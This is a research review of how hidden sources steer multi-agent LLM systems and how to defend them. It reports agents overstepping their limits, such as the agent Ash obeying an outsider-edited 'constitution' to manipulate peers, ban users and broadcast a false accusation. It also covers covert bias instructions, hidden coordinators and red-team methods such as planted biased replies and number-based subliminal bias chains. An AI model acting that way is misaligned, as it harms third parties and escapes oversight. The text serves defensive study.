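In the supplier scene, let 1 mean full support for the more expensive firm and 0 full support for the cheaper one. A steered peer stays fixed at 1. The listening agent starts at 0, has a susceptibility of 0.6, and gives equal weight to its own current opinion and the peer's. Its opinion in the next round is

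x(t+1) = 0.6 × (0.5x(t) + 0.5 × 1) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3x(t) + 0.3

The agent's opinion moves to 0.30, then 0.39, then about 0.42, and settles at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, the solution to x = 0.3x + 0.3. The agent never fully adopts the peer's opinion because its own starting opinion pulls it back in every round.

A third agent that is just like the listening agent but hears only from it would settle at 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.18. Each further step multiplies the influence by 0.43. But if the listening agent's susceptibility were 1, nothing would pull it back, and it would drift all the way to the peer's position. So would every equally susceptible agent further along.

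*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) tested how well this model describes real agents. Groups of four, six or eight agents answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. One agent in each group had instructions to treat a random wrong answer as its own belief, defend it and rebut the others. It wrote its own arguments. The other agents could see which answer it favoured, but not that the answer had been assigned. After every round, each agent gave a probability for each answer. The researchers later fitted the model's equation to these probabilities; the agents had not been told about it.

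The model fit the opinions closely. R², the share of the variation in opinions that it accounts for, ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 across six language models and two sets of questions. It was highest for Gemini 3 Flash and lowest for a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. When the researchers fitted only the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, R² was still between 0.766 and 0.968.

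The prediction test was fairly easy, though. Opinions in these groups usually settled in under ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing would change after round seven might also have done well. Refitting the model after each round improved its predictions, which suggests that the agents' weights or susceptibilities changed as they talked. In the chains of Hsu and colleagues, agents corrected an inherited verdict by more when it was further from their own, as the model predicts, but the correction grew more slowly than the gap, which departs from the model.

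### Which networks spread a bias

In this model, a steered agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. Suppose a network has one steered agent fixed at 1 and five honest agents like the one in the worked example, each giving half its weight to itself and dividing the rest equally among the agents it hears from. If the steered agent is the hub of a star, the only agent connected to all the others, the honest agents settle at 0.43. If every agent hears every other agent, they settle at 0.13. If the steered agent is at the edge of a star and can reach the others only through the hub, the honest agents average about 0.05.

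Abedini and colleagues found the same order in groups of six. They used questions that every honest agent eventually answered correctly when no attacker was present, and measured how often an agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one when an attacker was present. The rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% when all the agents were connected and 24% with the attacker at the edge. Only the order can be compared with the calculation, because the calculation gives average opinions while these rates count wrong answers of any kind.

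In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote the attacker's message themselves so that the attacker's skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Groups of five agents predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' replies with a fixed one that answered "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, with a bluntly sexist reason. The other agents could see the bias but didn't know that anyone had replaced the reply. The table shows how often later decisions changed when the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, one of the more easily influenced models.

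| Network | Whose replies the researchers replaced | Whose later decisions they checked | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | First agent | Second agent | About 25% |
| Chain | Second agent | Third agent | 32% |
| Star | Hub | The four outer agents | About 27% |
| Star | One to three outer agents | Hub | Almost none |
| Star | All four outer agents | Hub | About 13.5% |
| Every agent hears the other four | Four agents | All five | 12% |
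| Every agent hears three others | Four agents | All five | 10% |

Chains were the most vulnerable, and a replaced reply generally did more damage the closer it was to the final decision. With Gemma 4 26B, replacing the first agent's reply changed 17% of later decisions on average, while replacing the fourth agent's changed 30%. A bias that enters early passes through more agents that can correct it.

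The shape of the network is probably only part of the explanation. In the densely connected groups, every agent decided before hearing from anyone, whereas all but the first agent in a chain read a predecessor's verdict before deciding. An agent that has already decided may be harder to sway, whatever the shape of the network.

An agent can also change its decision without adopting the bias. Qwen3-8B did move towards the sexist answers, but when the researchers inserted random replies instead, its decisions still changed often, in no consistent direction. In chains, Gemma 4 26B's decisions changed easily but moved away from the bias.

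In a fifth arrangement, the chain closed into a loop, and the first agent revised its decision after hearing from the fifth. It changed 14% of its decisions when the researchers had replaced the fifth agent's reply, and 28% when they had replaced the fourth agent's reply and the fifth had passed the bias on in its own words. The effect doubled even though the extra step should have weakened it. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent could recognise and resist a crude statement of the bias, but not another agent's paraphrase of it. Nobody asked the agent what it had noticed, so this explanation remains a guess, but it fits the finding that the planted comments in the Taiwanese chains left almost no trace in the wording.

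Recognising the bias didn't always stop an agent from following it. The researchers read Qwen3-8B's explanations for income predictions that had been right until the replaced reply made them wrong. In some, the agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but reversed the decision anyway. For women, they now dismissed capital gains and education that they had previously found sufficient, while for men they accepted evidence they had previously found too weak. Another agent reading such an explanation would have little reason to suspect that its peer had followed the bias.

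### Whether the influence outlasts its source

A hidden source may have access to a peer for only a short time. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after that access ends. Panels of four agents scored job applicants over five rounds, reading each other's scores and reasons between rounds. For two of those rounds, one agent had secret instructions to favour some ethnic groups and one gender. The instructions told it to infer applicants' ethnicity and gender from clues such as hobbies and languages, keep the inference out of its answer, and defend its scores confidently in purely professional terms.

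This is close to the case of a peer that seems honest but is steered by an unseen party. The peer wrote its own words, but its colleagues didn't know about its instructions or their aim. To measure bias, the researchers took 200 pairs of job descriptions and résumés and made 40 versions of each résumé that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's ethnicity and gender. Any consistent difference in score between the versions therefore came from those details.

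The bias spread to the other evaluators and persisted after the researchers removed the biased instructions, even when each evaluator used a different language model. In a further test with Qwen3-30B, more bias remained when the instructions had lasted longer, and instructions given in early rounds affected the final scores far more than those given in later rounds.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model with fixed weights predicts the reverse, that later steering has more effect on the final opinion, because influence fades once the steering stops. In the worked example, if the peer is steered to argue for the expensive firm in the first two of four rounds and then sincerely supports the cheaper one, the listening agent's opinion rises to 0.39 and falls back to about 0.04 by the end. If the peer is steered in the last two rounds instead, the agent's opinion ends at 0.39.

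Two features of the hiring panels could explain the difference. First, agents became harder to persuade as they talked. Even on panels without a biased evaluator, the average score moved less than about a fifth as far between the last two rounds as between the first two, so a panel that absorbed a bias early would tend to keep it. Second, the biased reasons remained in the discussion after the instructions were gone. Evaluators had already read them and built on them in their own assessments, so each could keep picking up the bias from colleagues who had never received the instructions.

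If a steered peer has convinced its colleagues, removing it isn't enough to undo its influence, because they now hold the view sincerely. Huang and colleagues saw a related pattern in group chats, where ordinary agents that had privately adopted a false answer helped spread it. In the supplier scene, a listening agent that joined the discussion late would find several honest agents in favour of the expensive firm and no steered peer to detect.

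### Bias hidden in unrelated text

In the cases so far, a careful reader could have seen which way the messages leaned. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a preference that no message mentioned. They used the fact that instructing a language model to love a particular number can make it more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the number 613 makes lions a more likely answer. The researchers found such numbers by trying all 1,000 combinations of three digits.

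The researchers instructed the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and to spread that love. It sent a message to the second agent, which wrote to the third, and so on. The other agents had ordinary instructions to be helpful. Afterwards, the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations (under 1%) that had already named the target animal. The aim was hidden even from the agent doing the steering, whose instructions mentioned a number but no animal. A listening agent might have found the enthusiasm for 613 strange, but it could hardly have connected that enthusiasm to lions.

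Talking about any number can change how often a model names an animal, so the baseline is conversations about random numbers. The first agent named lions 20.2 times as often after a lion-linked number as after a random one, averaged over ten lion-linked numbers. The ratios for the next five agents were 6.3, 5.0, 3.3, 2.0 and 2.1. Across ten animals, the effect was statistically clear for nearly all in the first three agents, but for only three in the sixth.

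These ratios are less alarming than they sound because the baseline rates were tiny. The most effective number made the first agent name lions 1,386 times as often as a model with no prior conversation. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the baseline rate must have been below about 0.07%. The same number raised the sixth agent's rate to 9.4 times the baseline, or fewer than 7 answers in 1,000.

The researchers also looked for numbers that made a model more or less truthful, and passed them along a chain of three agents. On questions about common misconceptions, the average gap between the "truthful" and "deceitful" numbers was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The gaps are statistically clear but small. The conversation itself had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 78.7% to between 70.8% and 74.2%, whichever kind of number the agents had discussed.

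Two other limits make the method look weak as an attack on today's agents. The links between numbers and animals differ from model to model, so a chain of different models would probably break the effect, and the models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Still, the tests show that a bias can pass through several agents without appearing in the meaning of any message. A listening agent could not protect itself from such a bias by reading the messages more carefully.

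### Teams with a hidden coordinator

An intermediary can also be hidden from the team it coordinates, as in Fukui's experiment. Fukui compared teams that had a hidden coordinator with teams that had a visible leader and teams that had no leader, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, five agents living together faced increasingly coercive demands from an automated building manager, and each agent could speak publicly, write privately to itself or whisper to a teammate.

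The table shows what share of the agents' actions were private monologue, in the runs where every agent also had lengthy ethical instructions.

| Team | Leader or coordinator | Ordinary members |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden coordinator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
| No leader | None | 6.1% |

Members of teams with a hidden coordinator wrote to themselves about twice as often as members of other teams. Fukui interprets this as a kind of contamination, in which the hidden structure affected agents that didn't know about it. The keyword search of what the members wrote gave no evidence that they vaguely sensed something was wrong.

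A simpler explanation is that the members may have been responding to impersonal policy changes in an already coercive setting, and not to the coordinator being hidden. Visible leaders distributed summaries under their own names, whereas the coordinator's edits were announced as changes to team policy. The coordinator's own turn to monologue is even less surprising, since its instructions said that the members didn't know it existed. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to send the same edits in the same form and vary only whether the team knew who had made them.

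In a second task, the teams reviewed a software specification containing three planted errors. All 125 teams found at least one error, and the detection rate for each error was at least 98.4%, whether or not a hidden coordinator was present. However, the scoring was generous because it searched for keywords, and all 60 reviews of a specification without the errors also contained at least one keyword. The coordinator's job was also to organise the work, not to conceal the errors, so the result is weak evidence about coordinators that try to lead a team to a particular conclusion.

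### What happened in live systems

In laboratory chains, fixed rules determine who writes to whom. Agents in everyday use also keep notes, follow documents and choose whom to contact, and steering can spread through each of these. *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a small group of agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and a shared chat server.

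A researcher persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to help write a "constitution" for managing the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document stayed on a public website where the researcher could keep editing it, and Ash had no way to detect changes. The researcher then added invented holidays, each with its own rules of behaviour. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash followed it and sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email. Ash also removed people from the server after the researcher added their names to a list of banned members.

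When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained what the document was for, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. Ash knew that someone else had helped write the rules, but an agent such as Jarvis, which received the link from Ash, saw a sincere recommendation from a peer and had no sign that an outsider could rewrite the text at any time. The case shows how a document that an outsider can edit could reach a second agent, but there is no report that Jarvis obeyed it.

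Files are a particularly effective intermediary because they outlast the conversation. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied how ideas and goals spread between agents through open persuasion, starting from one agent whose instructions contained the idea. Persuaded agents wrote the idea into files, where it survived even after the software cleared the agents' working memory. The idea did not spread to agents that were explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

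The agents in the live study were much better at spotting obvious attacks. Another researcher asked an agent to broadcast a fake system update containing encoded instructions for any agent that read it. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused to pass them on. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image. The constitution succeeded, perhaps because it began as a harmless joint project and its harmful rules looked like local customs.

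In another case, one agent warned another. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded both to deal with their emails, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug told Mira that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us", starting with a legitimate conversation about research and then asking for more and more access to their files. Mira accepted this and said it would stop fulfilling such requests from the researcher.

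Nobody had told Doug to look out for manipulation or to warn Mira. Doug had a second copy of the same request, much as the agents in Anthropic's scout experiment had overlapping reports, and this made the pattern easier to see than it would have been from either agent's emails alone. But the person Doug warned about had written to both agents directly, so the warning doesn't show that an agent can recognise a source hidden behind a peer.

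Mira also had to take Doug's accusation largely on trust, which a hidden source could exploit. In a later test, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and invented an emergency in which a named man was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list within minutes. The recipients saw an urgent warning from Ash, with nothing to show that an impostor had ordered it. Agreement between agents offers limited protection against this. Doug and Mira agreed that the email about their owner's stolen accounts was a trick, and one of them called their agreement "good redundancy", but both had trusted the same account.

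The impostor also told Ash to ask other agents to write about the man on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that registered 2.6 million accounts in its first weeks. Ash tried to post there too and failed only because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. If it had succeeded, the post would have looked to readers like one agent spontaneously warning others, when a person had ordered it.

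The same ambiguity affects any claim that agents on Moltbook persuade or organise one another. To distinguish posts that people directed from posts that agents wrote on their own initiative, researchers need evidence from outside the text, such as an agent's instructions or a record of what prompted it to act. In the live study, the software woke each agent every 30 minutes to look for work, yet people still initiated most of what the agents did. Faults in the scheduling software were partly responsible, but even after the researchers fixed them, the agents did not pursue longer plans of their own without explicit instructions.

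## Raising vigilance without rejecting honest peers

A hidden source could not steer an agent that ignored every message from its peers, but that agent would also miss honest warnings and corrections. Many defences that stop bad advice also stop some good advice. Developers also can't rely on adding honest peers to the conversation, which gave no reliable protection in Huang and colleagues' group chats.

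### Asking the agent to think again

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, saw six peers' answers and then answered again. The researchers scripted the peers' answers and included no reasons. The model did not know that the answers were scripted or whether they were right. The table shows the results when all six peers agreed.

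| Model | Abandoned a right answer when all peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

A test with only misleading peers would make Gemma look vigilant, but it hardly listened to anyone. Qwen followed almost everyone.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a split group, unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers that models abandoned by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised the share of errors that models corrected by only 18.8 points. But the comparison is uneven because the right answer already led in the split group, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making everyone agree on the right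 answer therefore changes the group less than making everyone agree on a single wrong one. The questions a model had got wrong were probably also harder, and bare answers gave it no help in solving them.

The researchers then tried two common ways of making models more careful, one of which was step-by-step reasoning. It reduced how often models abandoned a right answer when their peers all agreed on a wrong one, from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made them less likely to accept good corrections. One possible reason is that a model's written reasoning stays in the conversation and makes it more likely to keep its original answer, right or wrong.

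Asking the models to reconsider after hearing from their peers had a similar effect. The share of right answers abandoned fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and the share of errors corrected fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. If we count an accepted correction as a hit and an abandoned right answer as a false alarm, bias (c) rose from about −0.2 to 0.3, while sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from about −0.3 to −0.2. Reconsidering mostly sent the models back to their original answers without helping them judge which answer was right.

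### Demanding evidence

Basta and colleagues tested a more specific instruction. It told the agent to recheck its answer when faced with insistence, claimed expertise or reports that others agree, but to change the answer only if the check or a specific argument supported the change. The pressure came from simulated users, whom a model has more reason to obey than a peer. No hidden party was steering these users, and the agent didn't know whether they were right.

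The researchers used only questions that a model answered consistently. The user pushed a wrong answer if the model's was right, and pushed the right answer in the same way if the model's was wrong. The table shows how often three models gave in to a user who claimed expertise.

| Model | Evidence instruction | Gave in to a wrong user | Gave in to a right user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
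| GPT-6 Luna | No | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 0.7% | 31.9% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | No | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Yes | 78.0% | 86.7% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

With the instruction, GPT-6 Luna rarely gave in to wrong users, but it also accepted about half as many corrections, and its ability to tell right users from wrong ones (d′) changed little. Llama got better at telling them apart, although part of the measured gain arises because it had previously given in to nearly everyone, which makes d′ unreliable. The instruction didn't help Ministral.

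The agent might reject fewer honest peers in a real conversation. Under the instruction, it should also ask for reasons when the user gives none, but the scripted users never answered such questions. An honest peer could answer, and its reasons might persuade the agent. The agent would still have to judge those reasons, because a steered peer could offer some too.

Evidence that an agent can't check is a particular problem. In some conversations, the user cited a textbook, which was real when the user was right and invented when they were wrong. Compared with plain disagreement, a citation made five of the seven models more inclined to give in and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in to 97.3% of the wrong users and 92.7% of the right ones. Only the two GPT-6 models distinguished the two groups well, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8 under every kind of pressure.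 They may have recognised some of the real textbooks, and each model's right and wrong answers came from different questions, so these values reflect the test more than a fixed ability.

### When the lone dissenter is right

Demanding checkable evidence can backfire when only one honest peer has it. Anthropic tested a related problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. Facts shared by all the agents favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Nobody was steering the agents, but each learned what the others knew only if they mentioned it.

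A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 runs, but groups running on other models did so in 17% to 36%. If a majority means at least three votes out of four, agents voting at random would give the better option a majority about 31% of the time, so most of the weaker groups did little or no better than chance.

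These scores don't show how far distrust was to blame. An agent may have withheld its decisive fact or mentioned it without stressing it, or its partners may have heard the fact and discounted it. The listeners lacked vigilance only in the last case.

A lone honest dissenter can look just like a steered peer to its partners. Suppose one peer in the supplier scene reports that the cheaper firm is about to lose its licence. An honest peer that had seen the notice could send exactly the same message as a steered peer that had made the notice up. Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical in general would help them against the lying scouts in its other experiment but make them worse at hidden-profile tasks, and that making them more trusting would do the reverse. But Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that a more capable model can get better at judging whom to believe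 without just becoming more or less trusting.

Anthropic also points out that people rely on institutions as well as their own judgement. People who manipulate others risk their reputations, and courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents do not yet have equivalent institutions.

### A warning and a vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues tried two defences for agents that had readily followed an adviser with a hidden aim. One was a warning in the agents' instructions that the advice might be manipulative.

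The other defence is a "vigilance harness", a program that controls what the model sees and makes the final choice. It sends the model three separate queries:

- what action the adviser is recommending;
- how good that action is, from −1 to +1, without showing the adviser's argument;
- what the model would do without any advice.

The harness gives the adviser a weight λ, which starts at 0.5. If the model values the recommended action at v, the harness takes (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of such advice from a benevolent adviser and (1 − v)/2 as its likelihood from a malicious one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is benevolent is

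p = (1 + v)λ / ((1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ))

The weight then moves part of the way towards p:

λ_new = λ + α|v|(p − λ)

The step size α is 0.5. Multiplying by |v| means that advice of uncertain value hardly changes the weight. Finally, the harness takes the adviser's action if the new weight λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. Otherwise, it takes the model's own action.

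Suppose τ is 0.7 and the model values every suggestion at +0.54, the average for the honest adviser's choices. After one suggestion, p is 0.77 and the weight rises by 0.5 × 0.54 × 0.27, to 0.57. The next three suggestions raise it to 0.64, then to just under 0.70, and then to 0.75. The harness therefore first follows the adviser on its fourth suggestion.

A patient hidden source could exploit this. A fifth good suggestion would raise the weight to 0.79. If the peer then made a bad suggestion that the model valued at −0.47, the average for the malicious adviser, the weight would fall only to 0.74 and the harness would follow the advice. That one bad decision may be enough for the source, even though the harness would reject a second bad suggestion, which would lower the weight to 0.69.

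In the experiments, the warning raised the share of tasks solved by 18.1 percentage points when the advice was malicious and lowered it by 15.6 points when the advice was good. The harness raised it by 36.4 points in the first case and lowered it by 17.2 in the second. With the harness, the agents solved 66.9% of tasks when the adviser was malicious and 73.9% when it was honest. Both rates are close to the 71.2% they solved with no adviser, so the harness protected them largely by making them ignore advice.

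On these averages, the warning raises the overall success rate only if more than 46% of advisers are malicious (15.6/(15.6 + 18.1)), and the harness only if more than 32% are. Either defence would be worth using at a lower percentage if following bad advice did more harm than missing good advice, for example by installing a virus.

### Where the harness sets its threshold

In online shopping and code merging, the agent makes only one decision per task, so an honest adviser has no chance to earn trust over four suggestions. Robinson and colleagues describe no special rule for these tasks. If the weight starts at 0.5 each time, a single suggestion moves it to

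λ = 0.5 + 0.25v|v|

which always lies between 0.25 and 0.75. With τ at 0.7, the harness would follow only advice that the model valued above about +0.89. With τ at 0.8, it would never follow any. The results for different values of τ fit this calculation. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over shopping and code merging.

| Defence | Malicious advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
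| None | 31.3% | 95.0% |
| Harness, τ = 0.2 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 56.7% | 96.7% |
| Harness, τ = the model's estimated success rate | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Harness, τ = 0.8 | 66.7% | 69.2% |

Without advice, the agents solved 67.2% of these tasks. At a threshold of 0.2, the harness follows every suggestion, at 0.5 it follows any suggestion to which the model assigns a value above zero, and at 0.8 it follows none. The 0.5 threshold kept all the benefit of good advice and recovered about 70% of the loss from malicious advice. In these tasks, then, the harness distinguished good advice from bad quite well, and the large loss under good advice came mainly from a threshold that was too strict.

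The same setting failed in web navigation, where agents with good advice solved only 33.3% of tasks, far fewer than with no advice. There were only four such tasks, however. The models gave even the correct links values close to zero, so the harness had little information to use.

The harness depends on these valuations being accurate. In Sokoban, where the models judged bad moves less accurately, the simple warning worked better than the harness. In code merging, the warning added only 0.8 points under malicious advice, compared with 22.5 for the harness. The harness uses more computation because it queries the model three times for each decision.

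Hiding the adviser's argument shields the model from persuasion but also discards any new facts the argument contains. In a hidden-profile task, the harness would evaluate the lone dissenter's proposal using only what the listening agent already knew, and would probably reject it.

### Training on good and bad persuasion

Developers can also train a model to respond differently to persuasion. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. They privately instructed some speakers to persuade and others to be receptive or resistant, but no third party was involved. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring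 of two alternatives, balancing cases where the model should hold firm with cases where it should give way.

Models resisted misinformation best when they were trained only on cases where they should hold firm. Llama 3.1 70B originally adopted misinformation in 60.8% of cases, which fell to 15.1% after this one-sided training and 22.7% after balanced training. But the one-sided models also rejected good corrections. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

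Balanced training also helped models work together. Before training, when a strong model and a weak one discussed questions, their accuracy could fall by 8.7 points depending on which spoke first. Balanced training largely removed this effect and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. The trained models switched answers mainly because they found the proposed answer likely and their own unlikely, not because the other speaker sounded confident. This should help more against a peer that relies on a confident tone than against one that offers a plausible falsehood.

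Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied the same idea to conversations with users. After Llama 3.1 8B answered a multiple-choice question, a user spent three turns arguing for the correct answer if the model had been wrong, or for a wrong answer if it had been right. GPT-4o mini had written most of the user's arguments in advance, but Llama was not told this. The table shows the results on questions about safety, with d′ and c calculated from the two rates.

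| Defence | Abandoned a right answer | Accepted a correction | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 81.1% | 87.3% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Training to resist | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Balanced training | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Training only to resist persuasion produced a model that almost never changed its answer. Balanced training made the model much better at telling good persuasion from bad, and it still accepted most corrections. Accuracy on all the safety questions after misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. Some of this gain is unrelated to persuasion, because training also raised the model's accuracy before it saw any argument, from 72.0% to 89.0%. Without that improvement, the final figure would have been about 62%.

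The gain was much smaller on knowledge questions. After balanced training, the model still abandoned 73.5% of its right answers, down from 96.7%, and accepted 89.4% of corrections, down from 98.7%. Its d′ rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6, so most of the change was in bias. This is probably because the model could learn to recognise a safe answer, but it knew only about 37% of the answers to the knowledge questions and so had little to compare a false claim with.

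Tan and colleagues tested the model on new questions, but they drew these from the same two collections and used the same seven styles of persuasion as in training. A hidden source with a different approach might mislead the model more often. Training on peers' answers also doesn't always improve vigilance. In KAIROS, reinforcement learning made models more accurate overall but barely changed how much accuracy they lost when influenced by other players.

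### What message authentication can prove

The defences so far help an agent judge advice, while message authentication checks where it came from. With a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly these words, so the check fails if an interceptor changes any of them.

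Signatures require every agent to store and protect a secret key, which is a problem for agents that sometimes leak what they can read. Lun and colleagues therefore designed MIRROR, which needs no keys. The sender transmits its message over several routes, such as different gateway services. With five routes, three carry the full text and two carry only a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. The receiver calculates a digest from each full text it receives, compares these with the two digests sent directly, and accepts the message only if at least three of the five match. An interceptor that controls two routes can alter what they carry, but the receiver still accepts the original message because the other three digests match.

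In one test, attacks never succeeded when the interceptor controlled one or two of the five routes and always succeeded when it controlled three or more, as expected under the voting rule. MIRROR needed no extra language-model processing, whereas using a separate model to judge messages took 35 times as many tokens as having no defence.

The protection depends on the routes being independent. If one company runs three of the five, it can change the message by itself. Splitting the routes two, two and one among three companies prevents this, unless two of the companies secretly rely on the same infrastructure. All the routes in the experiments used the same underlying system, so the results don't show how independent such routes would be in practice.

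Authentication addresses only one of the three things a source can hide, which is who wrote the words, and it detects only changes made after the peer sends them. It would expose an interceptor that rewrites a supplier recommendation in transit. It could also expose edits like those of Fukui's hidden coordinator, provided the members had communication routes that the coordinator didn't control.

Lun and colleagues say their method offers no protection when the sender itself is compromised. It would not protect against the peer in Smith and colleagues' research forum, which wrote its own messages on secret instructions. It would also let through the first agent in the Taiwanese chains, which sincerely reported a view that selected comments had shaped.

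Agents can use a reliable check very well when its result determines what they should do. In another experiment by Basta and colleagues, customer-support agents could change the email address on an account only if the system reported the user as verified. Simulated users claimed authority, cited sources or kept insisting. Five of the seven models never changed an address without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they made the change for at least 98% of verified users. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned nearly all its correct answers when users pressed it.

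An agent that receives a signed supplier recommendation must still decide whether the advice is good. The signature might even make the agent less careful. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, models yielded more often to peers labelled "safety-aligned", and a "verified sender" label could have a similar effect. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Authentication makes reputation more useful because a peer's record, like the weight in the vigilance harness, is informative only if the same peer sent all the messages.
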